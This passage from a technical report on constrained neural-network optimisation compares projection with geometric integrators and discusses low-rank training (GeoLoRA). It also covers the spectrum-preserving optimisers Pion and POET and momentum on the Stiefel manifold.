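The argument depends on the exact motion staying on the set on its own. This is true when the loss does not depend on the scale of a layer's weights, but generally not when individual singular values are limited. If the gradient points partly out of the set, projection moves the weights by a distance of the same order as the step. The method should then be compared with the constrained flow. An Euler step followed by projection still matches that flow to first order in h, but a higher-order method would lose its advantage if it applied the constraint only at the end of the step.

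The sphere shows how large the remaining error is. Suppose the weights have length one, the gradient is constant and also has length one, and the learning rate is 0.1. As before, c is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the update that the optimiser subtracts. Solving the constrained flow exactly gives these angles, in radians:

| Cosine c | Constrained flow | Ordinary step, then projection | Tangent step, then retraction |
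|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.0576 | 0.0555 | 0.0599 |
| +0.8 | 0.0624 | 0.0651 | 0.0599 |

The exact angle lies between the other two in both rows, and neither method is clearly nearer. Most of the movement that projection undoes is therefore not an error of projection, because the constrained flow would never have made it. (The tangent step in the table keeps its natural length. Bernstein's rule, which restores the full length, follows another flow, one in which the weights always turn at the same speed.)

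### Projection can spoil long simulations

The textbook objection to projection is that it can let errors accumulate over thousands of steps. A numerical method is symmetric if a step backwards in time from the end point leads exactly to the starting point. The trapezoidal and midpoint rules are symmetric, but the explicit Euler method is not. For systems whose exact motion is reversible, symmetry tends to keep errors from accumulating in one direction. Ordinary projection destroys symmetry because it applies the correction only at the end of the step, while the reversed step would need it at the beginning.

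Hairer tested projection on a spinning rigid body. Its angular momentum, seen from the body, is a vector of constant length, so it moves on a sphere. The energy is also constant, which confines the vector to a closed curve on the sphere. Hairer ran the trapezoidal rule for 5,000 steps with the large step size h = 1. The solution had the right shape but left the sphere, and projecting after every step kept it on the sphere but made its path completely wrong. At h = 0.5, the energy of the projected solution drifted steadily from its true value, whereas the trapezoidal rule alone kept it close.

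The remedy is to make the projection symmetric. Before each step, the method moves the starting point off the surface by an amount μ along the perpendicular. It then takes the step and moves the result by the same μ along the perpendicular at the end point, choosing μ so that this last movement lands on the surface. The numerical solution stayed on the sphere and followed the right curve. The drawback is that the method must also solve an equation for μ at every step, which it does by iteration together with the equation for the step itself.

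Hairer also mentions recording the projected value after every step but continuing from the unprojected one, which takes less computation. This gave excellent results for the rigid body, but he warns that it evaluates the equation away from the surface, where the equation may behave quite differently. Something similar happens in a network that stores unconstrained weights and normalises them whenever it uses them.

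Hairer's follow-up paper shows that methods whose steps respect the constraint can fail in the same way. The Lie–Euler method multiplies the current point by an exact rotation, so it stays on the sphere without projection. In Hairer's rigid-body run, it still missed the closed curve because it did not conserve energy. He then ran a method that steps in flat coordinates on the tangent space and maps the result back to the surface, much as an optimiser with a retraction does. It also stayed on its surface but followed the wrong path. When he restored symmetry by placing the tangent space at the midpoint of the step instead of its beginning, the method followed the correct path.

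Conserving more quantities does not solve the problem either. When Hairer simulated the outer solar system and projected every Euler step onto the exact total energy and angular momentum, the planets still did not follow their correct orbits.

Symmetry separates the methods in these experiments, and methods of either kind can be symmetric or not. The two kinds also overlap formally. Norton, McLaren and colleagues (2013), in *Projection methods and discrete gradient methods for preserving first integrals of ODEs*, prove that linear projection methods are a subset of discrete gradient methods, a family whose steps conserve a quantity by construction. The match between a projected Euler step and a slightly shorter midpoint step is a simple case of such an overlap.

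### Dissipation, noise and large steps

A simulated planet should still be on its orbit after a million steps, whereas training should settle where the loss is low, wherever it started. Gradient flow is dissipative, meaning that the loss, which plays the part of energy, steadily falls (at the rate ‖∇L‖²), so there is no closed orbit to preserve.

Symmetry can even reduce accuracy in this setting. Along a steep direction of the loss, the exact flow might multiply a weight by e^(−10), or about 0.00005, during one step. The symmetric midpoint rule multiplies it by −2/3, so the weight changes sign at every step and decays slowly. The implicit Euler method, which uses the rate of change at the end of the step and is not symmetric, multiplies the weight by 1/11, which is much closer to the exact result.

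Momentum makes the comparison with mechanics closer, since the weights then behave like a ball rolling downhill with friction. In *On dissipative symplectic integration with applications to gradient-based optimization*, França, Jordan and Vidal (2020) studied what remains of symplectic theory when there is friction. Ordinary symplectic integrators are stable because they almost perfectly conserve a shadow energy, a slightly altered version of the true energy. A system with friction has no conserved energy to alter, so França and colleagues treat time as an extra position with its own momentum, which gives a larger system that does conserve energy. They apply a symplectic integrator to this larger system and then discard the extra variables.

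Their main theorem compares the loss f that such a method of order r reaches at time t with the loss of the exact motion:

f(numerical) − f(minimum) = f(exact) − f(minimum) + O(h^r e^(−d(t))),

where d(t) is a function that grows with time and reflects the friction. The method therefore converges at the rate of the continuous system, provided that the friction is strong enough. The error term fades by itself as t grows, and França and colleagues conclude that higher-order integrators are probably not needed for optimisation. The guarantee has a time limit, but a generous one. With the constants in the bound set to one, it lasts for about 60,000 steps at h = 0.1 and 10⁴³ steps at h = 0.01.

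The practical gains were smaller than the theory might suggest. On 50 random quadratic problems with 1,000 variables, the structure-preserving method converged every time with steps of up to 0.9, compared with 0.5 for Nesterov's method, a standard form of accelerated gradient descent. The larger step made the new method faster on these problems, but França and colleagues stress that the two perform similarly. When they trained a small neural network to model a magnet, both methods gave essentially the same results.

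They also point out that the heavy-ball method, the classical form of momentum, is a structure-preserving discretisation of a system with constant friction. Most deep-learning optimisers build on this method, which has the property even without a constraint, so the property gives no reason to prefer a tangent step to a projection.

Betancourt, Jordan and Wilson (2018), in *On Symplectic Optimization*, found a similar benefit on a quadratic problem with 50 variables. Their symplectic method remained stable at a step size of 0.25, where a version of Nesterov's method diverged. Close to the minimum, however, Nesterov's method converged faster because it contains a small component of gradient flow. Adding such a component to the symplectic method can recover the speed, but no mechanical energy function can generate a gradient flow, so the combined method no longer preserves the symmetries that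 made the original stable.

Gradient noise is a more serious problem for symplectic integrators in deep learning. A symplectic integrator is accurate because its errors cancel over many steps, though any single step may be quite inaccurate. Betancourt and colleagues explain that noisy gradients bias the integrator away from the true path, because the system moves too fast for the noise to average out.

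A geometric integrator can also preserve dissipation. A Lyapunov function never rises along the exact solution, and for a gradient flow the loss is one such function. In *Geometric Integration Methods that Preserve Lyapunov Functions*, Grimm and Quispel use projection to construct integrators of any order that keep a given Lyapunov function from rising. Their approach would be hard to use in training, because each step uses only a batch of the data and the full loss is unknown.

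The most basic requirement, that the weights satisfy the constraint, still applies in training. It doesn't depend on conserved energy, small steps or exact gradients. *Optimization on manifolds* meets it for momentum methods with a version of RATTLE, an integrator from molecular dynamics, that maintains the constraint while friction removes energy. Projection also meets it after every step, however noisy the update.

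### A rank constraint that defeats the ordinary step

For at least one kind of constraint, an ordinary step works badly and numerical analysis has supplied a fix. *GeoLoRA* (Schotthöfer, Ceruti and colleagues, 2024) studies low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a large model by adding a small trainable correction to its fixed weight matrices. The constraint is on the correction's rank, not its norm. A correction of rank r has only r non-zero singular values, but the constraint doesn't limit their size.

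One can write the correction as W = USVᵀ, where U and V have r orthonormal columns and S is a small r×r matrix. If G is the gradient with respect to W, the constrained flow for U is

dU/dt = −(I − UUᵀ)GVS⁻¹,

with a similar equation for V. The inverse of S causes the trouble. Singular values of 10 and 0.000001 turn into factors of 0.1 and 1,000,000, so some directions change ten million times faster than others. Numerical analysts call such a system stiff. An explicit method has to take steps short enough for the fastest direction, and then the slow ones hardly move.

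Most LoRA methods avoid the inverse by running gradient descent on U, S and V at the same time. This multiplies the gradient by S instead, which reverses the imbalance, so directions with small singular values barely change. It also follows a different flow, which can stop at a point where some allowed direction would still lower the loss.

GeoLoRA's repair is a change of variables. Let K = US. The product rule gives

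dK/dt = (dU/dt)S + U(dS/dt) = −(I − UUᵀ)GV − UUᵀGV = −GV,

and the inverse has disappeared. GeoLoRA takes an ordinary gradient step on K, and a matching one for V. It then orthonormalises the old and new columns together, which doubles the rank, and finally drops the smallest singular values. This last operation is a projection back to low rank, so the geometric method ends with a correction too.

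Schotthöfer and colleagues illustrate the difference on a 20×20 target matrix with singular values of 15 and 2. All methods started at rank 4, with singular values from 10 down to 0.000001. Simultaneous gradient descent on the factors oscillated and still had a loss of 1.7 after 1,000 iterations. AdaLoRA, an existing method that adapts the rank, ended at rank 5 with a loss of 1.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, GeoLoRA recovered rank 2 and both singular values.

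The paper gives the largest stable learning rate for the simultaneous method as 0.178 in the text and 0.00178 in a figure caption. Only the smaller number can be right near the solution, because the loss there has a curvature of 15² = 225 in some directions of U, and gradient descent is unstable at learning rates above 2/225, or about 0.009.

The advantage was smaller on real tasks. Schotthöfer and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on eight standard tests of language understanding. GeoLoRA scored higher than AdaLoRA on five and lower on three, always by less than 0.7 points. It also used fewer trainable parameters and ran slightly faster on most tests.

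Their error bound is also instructive for norm constraints. With learning rate η, the distance between GeoLoRA's weights and those of the full gradient flow is at most

c₁ε + c₂η + c₃ϑ/η,

where ε measures how far the gradient points out of the low-rank set and ϑ is the error of each truncation. The constants don't depend on the singular values, which is what makes the method robust. The last term grows as the learning rate falls, because covering the same stretch of training then takes more steps, each with its own truncation error. Newhouse and colleagues' hard cap has the same weakness late in training.

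Later work has extended these integrators and found their limits. *A geometric framework for momentum-based optimizers for low-rank training* (Schotthöfer, Klein and Kusch, 2025) shows that ordinary momentum on the separate factors need not converge to the best low-rank solution. *An Augmented Backward-Corrected Projector Splitting Integrator for Dynamical Low-Rank Training* offers another way to handle the stiffness. *Stabilizing the Dynamic Low-Rank Training* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reports a result more troubling for the approach. With dynamic low-rank training, the 2022 predecessor of GeoLoRA, an image classifier compressed by about 70% from the start ended with test accuracy 25.9% below that of the uncompressed network.

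Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the tangent projection. They derive how the best rank-r approximation of the full weights would move and show that the tangent projection omits a term. The size of this term depends on σ′/(σ² − σ′²), where σ is a singular value that the method keeps and σ′ is one that it discards. With σ = 1, this ratio is about 0.1 for σ′ = 0.1 and 4.7 for σ′ = 0.9. Their own method stores the most important discarded directions for use in the next step, and it trained successfully where the earlier method collapsed. The missing term may not fully explain the failure. In the last two layers, the discarded singular values held more than 98% of the squared Frobenius norm, so perhaps no matrix of such low rank could have been a good replacement for the original.

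These difficulties come from the curvature of the low-rank set, which at any point is the inverse of the smallest non-zero singular value and so has no upper limit. A sphere of radius R has curvature 1/R everywhere. The Stiefel manifold also has the same curvature at every point, because a rotation or reflection can carry any of its points to any other. A norm or orthogonality constraint therefore doesn't produce the kind of stiffness that GeoLoRA was built to overcome, and it causes much less trouble for an ordinary step followed by projection.

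## How can an update rotate a matrix without changing its singular values?

Some geometric integrators keep a point on a sphere by multiplying it by a rotation. A weight matrix has an input side and an output side, and an optimiser can rotate both. It replaces W by PWQ, where P and Q are orthogonal matrices, which change the directions of vectors but not their lengths. If W = UΣVᵀ, then

PWQ = (PU) Σ (QᵀV)ᵀ,

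(PU)ᵀ(PU) = UᵀPᵀPU = UᵀU = I.

QᵀV has orthonormal columns for the same reason, so the first line is a singular value decomposition of the new matrix with the old Σ. The singular values are therefore unchanged, however large the rotations are. For example, the matrix with singular values 2 and 0.5 from the start of the report is diag(2, 0.5) rotated by 53 degrees.

Conversely, if two matrices of the same shape have the same singular values, some orthogonal P and Q turn one into the other, so these updates can reach every matrix with the original singular values. Keeping the singular values fixed removes few directions of movement. An n×n matrix has n² entries but only n singular values, so if these are distinct, n² − n directions remain free. For n = 2,048, the constraint removes one direction in every 2,048.

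### From skew-symmetric matrices to rotations

An optimiser needs small rotations that it can compute from a gradient. They come from skew-symmetric matrices (Aᵀ = −A). The matrix exponential is the series

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

If A is skew-symmetric, the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. If A has rows (0, −θ) and (θ, 0), then exp(A) is the rotation through θ radians. For a larger skew-symmetric A, exp(A) combines independent rotations of this kind, each in its own plane.

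The Cayley transform, written here as (I − A/2)⁻¹(I + A/2), agrees with the exponential up to second order. It turns the plane through 2 arctan(θ/2) instead of θ, as the implicit midpoint rule did earlier. Cutting the series short takes less work, but the result is no longer exactly orthogonal:

| Map | Exactly orthogonal | Turn for θ = 0.1 | Main work for an n×n matrix A |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(A) | yes | 0.1 | several matrix products and a linear solve |
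| Cayley transform | yes | 0.09992 | one linear solve, about 2.7n³ operations |
| I + A + A²/2 | no | 0.10017 | one matrix product, 2n³ operations |
| I + A | no | 0.09967 | none |

The Cayley transform and the second-order series need similar numbers of operations. However, the Cayley transform requires a linear solve, which is less suited to graphics processors than the matrix products in the series, for the same reasons that a singular value decomposition is.

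### How truncation errors build up

For a rotation by θ, the second-order series multiplies a vector's length by

√((1 − θ²/2)² + θ²) = √(1 + θ⁴/4).

This is about 1 + θ⁴/8, so a single step does almost no harm. The errors compound, though, because each new matrix is the starting point for the next step. A vector of length one that turns through the same angle 100,000 times ends up with these lengths:

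| Terms kept | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| up to A | 148 | about 10²¹⁶ |
| up to A² | 1.0001 | 3.5 |
| up to A³ | 0.99996 | 0.66 |
| up to A⁴ | 1.0000 | 0.9993 |

The second-order series lengthens the vector by about 0.01% at the smaller angle, but makes it 3.5 times as long at the larger one. With the cubic term, the vector shrinks instead, more slowly than it grew, and the error becomes really small only with the fourth-order term.

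The matrix E = I + A + A²/2 approximates a rotation when A is skew-symmetric and the rotation angles are small. Since EᵀE = I + A⁴/4 and A⁴ has no negative eigenvalues, E never shortens a vector. Each update can therefore only preserve or increase the singular values of the weights, so errors from successive updates never cancel. The approximation is safe only if the angles are kept small.

### How Pion takes a step

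Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pion*, build an optimiser for language models on this principle. (Confusingly, *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) gives the same name to an unrelated optimiser that filters small singular values out of the momentum.) Their derivation starts by writing W as IWI and treating the two identity matrices as variables. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is GWᵀ for the left identity and WᵀG for the right one. Only the skew-symmetric part of each produces a rotation, so Pion subtracts the transposes:

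G_left = GWᵀ − WGᵀ, G_right = WᵀG − GᵀW.

The basic update is then

W ← exp(−ηG_left) W exp(−ηG_right).

If the weight matrix W and its gradient G are both diagonal, then GWᵀ and WᵀG are symmetric. The differences GWᵀ − WGᵀ and WᵀG − GᵀW are therefore zero, and the weights don't move. Following this gradient would change only the singular values, which the method keeps fixed.

For momentum, Pion keeps running averages of G_left and G_right, and of their squared entries. It divides each average entry by the square root of the matching average square, as Adam does. Entries mirrored across the diagonal of a skew-symmetric matrix have the same square, so the result is still skew-symmetric. In tests on a 60-million-parameter model, this version converged faster than versions that averaged the ordinary gradient.

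The basic rule doesn't control the size of the step well. To first order, it changes the weights by −η(G_leftW + WG_right), and W enters each term twice, so doubling the weights quadruples the step for the same gradient. Shi and colleagues found very different update sizes even among matrices of the same shape in one layer. Let A_left and A_right be the negatives of the normalised averages. Pion multiplies both by

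α = c√(d_out d_in) / ‖A_leftW + WA_right‖_F,

where d_out and d_in are the dimensions of W. The root-mean-square change per weight is then about cη, with c = 0.2 in the experiments. Without this scaling, the method diverged at large learning rates, and with momentum it was stable only at extremely small ones.

Pion replaces the exponential with its second-order series. Shi and colleagues compared series of order one to four with the Cayley transform. The first-order version harmed convergence and distorted the singular values, while the second-order one preserved them nearly as well as the higher orders. The small rotation angles explain this better than the reason Shi and colleagues give, which is that errors do not compound because every update starts from the identity. Errors do not compound in P and Q, but they pass into W and stay there. In their largest run, the peak learning rate was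 0.0005, so a typical weight changed by at most about 0.0001 per step. If the weights start at a typical size of 0.02, a common choice, the average rotation is about 0.005 radians. At that angle, 400,000 steps would lengthen a vector by only 0.003%, although planes that turn much faster than average would drift more.

Pion can also rotate only one side of W per step, alternating between left and right, which roughly halves the work of applying the update. On the 60-million-parameter model, this raised the final loss only from 3.3575 to 3.3654. Another variant fixes the spectral norms of the left and right generators (the skew-symmetric matrices in the exponentials), which bounds the spectral norm of the step relative to that of W. With it, the best learning rate stayed the same as the model's hidden size grew from 128 to 512.

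### Pion's results

The main experiment trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text. Pion, with alternating updates, reached a validation loss of 2.7350, slightly worse than Muon's 2.7225 but substantially better than AdamW's. Pion had the highest average score on eight standard benchmarks, with 47.69% against Muon's 46.34%. All three optimisers used the same peak learning rate, chosen to suit AdamW, so tuning it separately for each might change the rankings.

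The evidence for stability is stronger. During the same run, activations grew steadily under AdamW and Muon but stayed almost flat under Pion. Shi and colleagues then removed all normalisation layers from the 60-million-parameter model. AdamW and Muon soon failed with numerical overflow, while Pion trained on all 9.6 billion tokens. The advantage was much smaller on a 200-layer model, where the average local fluctuation of the loss was 0.0892 for Pion, 0.0927 for Muon and 0.0931 for AdamW.

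Shi and colleagues measured the cost on eight H100 graphics processors:

| | AdamW | Muon | Pion | Pion without averages of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory per processor (GB) | 51.6 | 47.3 | 59.8 | 45.3 |
| Time per step (seconds) | 0.393 | 0.551 | 0.568 | 0.568 |

Pion was 44% slower per step than AdamW but only 3% slower than Muon. Its memory use comes from storing square matrices for both sides of each weight matrix. These take twice the space of AdamW's running averages when the weight matrix is square, and 4.25 times the space when it is four times as long as it is wide. Dropping the averages of squares halves this, but the rest should still take at least as much space as AdamW's averages. The saving in the last column must come partly from some other difference in the implementation.

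The team fine-tuned models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics or code. Pion had the best scores on code, beating AdamW by 1.2 points on the smaller model and 0.2 on the larger. AdamW was slightly ahead on mathematics. These differences are small, and all the optimisers again shared one learning rate.

Pion did better in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises problems whose answers a program can check. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 36.1% with Qwen3-1.7B, against 34.8% for AdamW and 32.1% for Muon. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the scores were 38.3%, 36.0% and 37.3% respectively. These Pion scores come from alternating updates. When Pion rotated both sides at every step, it scored only 33.1% and 36.0% on the two models, although that version preserves the spectrum just as well. Shi and colleagues attribute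 Pion's gains to the preserved spectrum, but the alternation also seems to matter, and they suggest that it encourages exploration.

### POET, the reparameterised forerunner

Pion grew out of POET, a method introduced a year earlier in *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025). POET writes the weight matrix as PW₀Q, keeps the random starting matrix W₀ fixed, and trains P and Q with an ordinary optimiser. After training, it multiplies the three matrices together, so the finished network is no slower to use.

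P and Q can have more entries than W itself, so POET trains only small orthogonal blocks of them at a time. At regular intervals, 400 steps by default, it multiplies the blocks into the weights, resets them to the identity and chooses new ones. Each block is a Cayley transform (I + S)(I − S)⁻¹ of a trainable skew-symmetric matrix S. To avoid the inverse, POET uses the Neumann series

(I − S)⁻¹ ≈ I + S + S² + … + Sᵏ,

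which converges only if the spectral norm of S is below one. The resets help to keep S small.

The approximate transform equals the exact one multiplied by I − Sᵏ⁺¹. For a plane rotation with S of norm t and k = 1, this factor lengthens every vector by 1 + t², or 1% for t = 0.1. On a 130-million-parameter model, training with k = 1 diverged. With k = 2, it reached a perplexity of 22.56, and with k = 5, 20.19. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

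The largest model in the study had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens. On this model, POET reached a perplexity of 13.70 with 407 million trainable parameters, compared with 14.73 for AdamW with 1.21 billion. However, POET was slow and used a lot of memory. *POET-X* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced its memory use threefold and made it eight times faster, mainly by reorganising the matrix products. On a model with about three billion parameters, POET-X reached a perplexity of 12.05, which was better than AdamW's 12.69 but worse than Muon's 11.45.

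Pion removes the auxiliary matrices and rotates the weights directly, in effect resetting P and Q to the identity after every step. Shi and colleagues made this change because training P and Q separately caused loss spikes and made momentum difficult to design. Pion loses POET's memory advantage because it works with full-sized generators.

### The case for a frozen spectrum

POET and Pion both keep the singular values fixed at their random initial values. The POET and Pion papers give two main reasons for this. A fixed spectral norm limits how much each layer can amplify its input, which fits the stability results. Some bounds on the error on new data also grow with the spectral norms of the weights, so fixing the norms keeps those bounds from getting worse during training.

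The other reason is hyperspherical energy, which measures how evenly the directions of a layer's neurons are spread over a sphere. It sums the inverse distances between the neurons' normalised weight vectors, so it is low when they are far apart. Earlier work links low energy to better performance on new data, and random Gaussian weights start with low energy.

Shi and colleagues state that Pion preserves this energy, but that is true only of rotations on one side. Suppose the columns of diag(2, 1) are the weight vectors of two neurons. They are perpendicular, and a rotation from the left keeps them perpendicular. A 45-degree rotation from the right gives columns proportional to (2, 1) and (−2, 1), which are about 127 degrees apart. Qiu and colleagues make the weaker claim that POET keeps the energy low in expectation, because rotating a random Gaussian matrix doesn't change its distribution.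 Strictly, this requires the rotations to be independent of the starting weights, but training chooses them using gradients that depend on those weights. The energy did stay low in their measurements on a 60-million-parameter model.

### Does training need to change the singular values?

Shi and colleagues give a simple example in which fixed singular values keep training from reaching the minimum. The loss is ½‖W − 2I‖_F², and training starts at W = I. The minimum is at 2I, whose singular values all equal two, but Pion can reach only matrices whose singular values all equal one. The identity has the lowest loss of these, so Pion never changes W, and the loss stays at n/2 for an n×n matrix. Their convergence proof is limited in the same way, since it guarantees that the gradient vanishes along the allowed directions but not that the full gradient does. In a real network, a trainable gain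 could supply the missing factor of two, but it could not change the ratios between the singular values.

The starting spectrum affects how well POET performs. Qiu and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter model with POET from four initialisations. Gaussian weights with normalised neurons gave a perplexity of 25.37, two other Gaussian schemes gave 25.79 and 26.22, and a matrix with all singular values equal to one gave 27.29. AdamW reached 26.68 on the same model, better than POET with equal singular values but worse than POET with the other three initialisations. A run that starts with all singular values equal to one stays on the Stiefel manifold, up to approximation error, so its result suggests that this stricter constraint may hurt performance. However, the initialisations also differ in overall scale, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the spectrum's shape.

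Ordinary training changes the spectrum considerably. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the largest singular values grow disproportionately. *Diffract* (2026) finds that spectra initially follow the law for random matrices and then develop a heavy tail of large values, which it calls necessary but not sufficient for better performance. Pion's 1.3-billion-parameter model came within 0.013 of Muon's loss with its starting spectra almost intact, so the heavy tail is not strictly necessary.

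A flat spectrum may not be what makes training work. In *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, Goyal and Ramkumar (2026) applied Muon's matrix sign only to singular values of the momentum above or below a threshold. On a small language model, applying it to all but the few largest gave a loss of 3.309, close to full Muon's 3.280. They conclude that Muon succeeds by amplifying directions with small singular values in the update. Shrinking the largest singular values of the update keeps the spectrum of the weights flat but doesn't explain the lower loss.

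The point at which an optimiser fixes the singular values may matter more than the fact that it fixes them. According to *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026), their relative sizes settle much earlier in pretraining than the weights do. An optimiser could therefore let the singular values change freely until their relative sizes settle and then fix them, whereas POET and Pion fix them before that point.

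The best evidence for holding the singular values fixed late in training comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *ISO* that changes to the singular values made up only about 2% of the total weight change in a reinforcement-learning run, compared with 32% in the supervised fine-tuning before it. However, a random update to a matrix of width 2,048 would also have about 1/√2048, or 2.2%, of its length in the directions that change the singular values, so the 2% does not show that reinforcement learning avoids changing them.

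Their interventions are more convincing. Restoring the original singular values after reinforcement learning, while keeping the new singular vectors, preserved most of the improvement. They also trained a four-billion-parameter model with its singular values fixed from the start of reinforcement learning. It needed 260 updates to reach the accuracy AdamW reached after 400, took 34% less time to get there, and finished 2.2 percentage points ahead.

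## How can momentum respect the constraint?

Momentum combines gradients computed at earlier weights, so on a curved constraint set it may not be tangent to the set at the current weights. An optimiser can therefore return the weights to the set after every step and still have momentum that points off it. If momentum is treated as the velocity of the weights, as in mechanics, it should be tangent to the set at every moment.

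### A velocity left behind on a circle

Let the weights be the point (1, 0) on the unit circle and let their velocity be (0, 1), which is tangent there. A step of h = 0.1 moves the weights to (1, 0.1), and dividing by their length returns them to the circle at (0.995, 0.0995). The velocity is still (0, 1), but at the new point it has a component of 0.995 along the circle and one of 0.0995 pointing outwards.

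Without friction or a loss, the point should circle for ever at speed 1. But if the velocity never changes, each step goes straight up, so the point climbs more and more slowly towards the top of the circle and stays there. The weights satisfy the constraint throughout, but the velocity ends up pointing directly outwards, and projection then undoes every step completely.

Uncorrected momentum causes less error in training, because the momentum factor μ makes old velocities fade. Suppose the loss pushes the weights along the circle with a constant force of 1, and μ = 0.9. On a straight line, the momentum would settle at 10. On a circle where the weights turn by 0.01 radians per step, the uncorrected momentum tilts outwards by about 5 degrees, and its component along the circle settles at 9.92. At 0.1 radians per step, the tilt is 41 degrees and the component is only 5.50. For small angles,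 the tilt is about μ/(1 − μ) times the angular step, so it is 11 times as large at μ = 0.99 as at μ = 0.9.

### Projecting or transporting the momentum

The simplest remedy is to project the momentum onto the tangent space at the new weights. For a momentum M and weights W on the Stiefel manifold, *Foundations of Riemannian Geometry for Riemannian Optimization* (2026) gives the formula

M ← M − ½W(WᵀM + MᵀW).

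Li and colleagues do this when they train their StelLA add-on matrices, since a gradient combined with momentum may no longer be tangent.

The more exact remedy is parallel transport, which carries a tangent vector along the surface without shortening it or turning it more than the surface requires. On a circle, this means turning the velocity through the same angle as the weights. The table applies the remedies to the frictionless point, with angles in radians:

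| Treatment of the velocity, h = 0.1 | Angle after 10 steps | Angle after 50 steps | Speed along the circle after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 0.85 | 1.55 | 0.02 |
| Projected onto the new tangent | 0.98 | 4.49 | 0.82 |
| Turned with the weights | 1.00 | 4.98 | 1 |
| Exact motion | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Projection loses some speed because it removes the outward component of the momentum without restoring the length. The loss is second order in the step, consistent with the statement in *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) that projection agrees with parallel transport to first order. In the first step, projection removes 0.5% of the speed, while a momentum factor of 0.9 removes 10%. With the constant push and turns of 0.1 radians, projected momentum settles at 9.57, against 10 for transported momentum. Projection therefore recovers most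 of the speed that uncorrected momentum loses.

An optimiser can also project only the step, not the stored momentum. The OrthMuon algorithm in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) accumulates ordinary momentum, applies Newton–Schulz iteration, and projects the resulting update. The step is then tangent, but the stored momentum keeps its outdated components, which influence the approximate matrix sign that Newton–Schulz computes.

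### Storing momentum in fixed coordinates

Another way to avoid the problem is to describe the velocity in coordinates that do not depend on the weights. On a circle, the angular velocity is enough. If W is a square orthogonal matrix, every tangent direction has the form WS with S skew-symmetric, so the optimiser can store S. Sums of skew-symmetric matrices are skew-symmetric, so the optimiser can average old and new gradients in this form. *Quantitative Convergences of Lie Group Momentum Optimizers* (2024) calls this left-trivialisation, and *Convergence of Kinetic Langevin Monte Carlo on Lie groups* (2024) compares S to angular momentum. Pion's averages of G_left and G_right use the same idea on both sides of the matrix.

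Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Infeasible Momentum Orthogonalized Methods for Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold*, extend it to a Muon-like method for rectangular matrices. Their optimiser, Landom, averages the skew-symmetric part of GWᵀ, takes the matrix sign Ω of the average, and moves the weights along −ΩW. The matrix sign of a skew-symmetric matrix is again skew-symmetric, so

(ΩW)ᵀW + Wᵀ(ΩW) = Wᵀ(Ωᵀ + Ω)W = 0,

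and the direction is tangent even though the matrix sign comes last. MACRO applies the matrix sign to a tangent momentum directly and can lose tangency. The equation also holds when W has drifted off the manifold, which matters for Landom because it has no retraction and relies on a separate pull towards the manifold.

The disadvantage is that the average takes more memory. For an n×m weight matrix with n larger than m, the average is an n×n matrix, so a 4,096×1,024 layer needs four times the memory of ordinary momentum.

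### The Momentum Stiefel Optimizer

Instead of repairing the momentum after each step, an optimiser can move the weights and the velocity together. Kong, Wang and Tao (2022), in *Momentum Stiefel Optimizer, with Applications to Suitably-Orthogonal Attention, and Optimal Transport*, derive such a method from mechanics. They start with the kinetic energy minus the loss and multiply it by a growing function of time, which introduces friction. The resulting motion, for weights W with orthonormal columns and velocity Z, is

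dW/dt = Z,

dZ/dt = −γZ − WZᵀZ − [G − ½W(WᵀG + GᵀW)].

The terms in the second line are friction, a force that bends the path along the manifold, and the tangent part of the gradient. On the unit circle, WZᵀZ is the weight vector times the squared speed, which is the centripetal acceleration. If the weights start on the manifold with a tangent velocity, the exact motion stays on the manifold and its velocity stays tangent.

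(These formulas use the ordinary Euclidean measure of speed. Kong and colleagues allow a family of measures, and in their main experiments they used another member, which changes only some coefficients.)

A straightforward discretisation would lose both properties, so Kong and colleagues split the velocity into

Z = WY + V, with Yᵀ = −Y and WᵀV = 0.

WY rotates the columns of W within the space they span, and V tilts that space. For a 384×32 matrix, Y has 496 independent entries and V has 11,264. Y is as easy to maintain as Pion's skew-symmetric averages because it remains valid whatever W is, whereas V's validity depends on the current weights.

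They then divide the motion into simpler flows that the optimiser can follow one after another:

| Flow | Weights | Skew part Y | Remainder V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | fixed | fixed | dV/dt = −γV − VY − (I − WWᵀ)G |
| Rotation | dW/dt = WY | dY/dt = −γY − ½(WᵀG − GᵀW) | fixed |
| Tilt | dW/dt = V | fixed | dV/dt = −WVᵀV |

The flows' right-hand sides add up to the full motion, and each flow on its own keeps the columns of W orthonormal, Y skew-symmetric and V perpendicular to W.

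Following the rotation exactly would require a matrix exponential. Kong and colleagues replace it with W + hWY, which leaves the columns slightly non-orthonormal but within the same span, so they are still perpendicular to V. The tilt step then repairs the columns:

Ŵ = W + hVWᵀW,

V′ = V − hWVᵀV,

W′ = Ŵ(ŴᵀŴ)^(−1/2).

The inverse square root is the polar retraction from earlier in the report. It restores W′ᵀW′ = I exactly, whatever error the rotation left. It also keeps the velocity perpendicular to the weights. Expanding ŴᵀV′ with WᵀV = 0 leaves only the terms −hWᵀWVᵀV and +hWᵀWVᵀV, which cancel, so V′ is perpendicular to the columns of Ŵ. Multiplying Ŵ from the right only mixes those columns, so V′ is also perpendicular to the columns of W′, and the momentum needs no correction at the end of the step.

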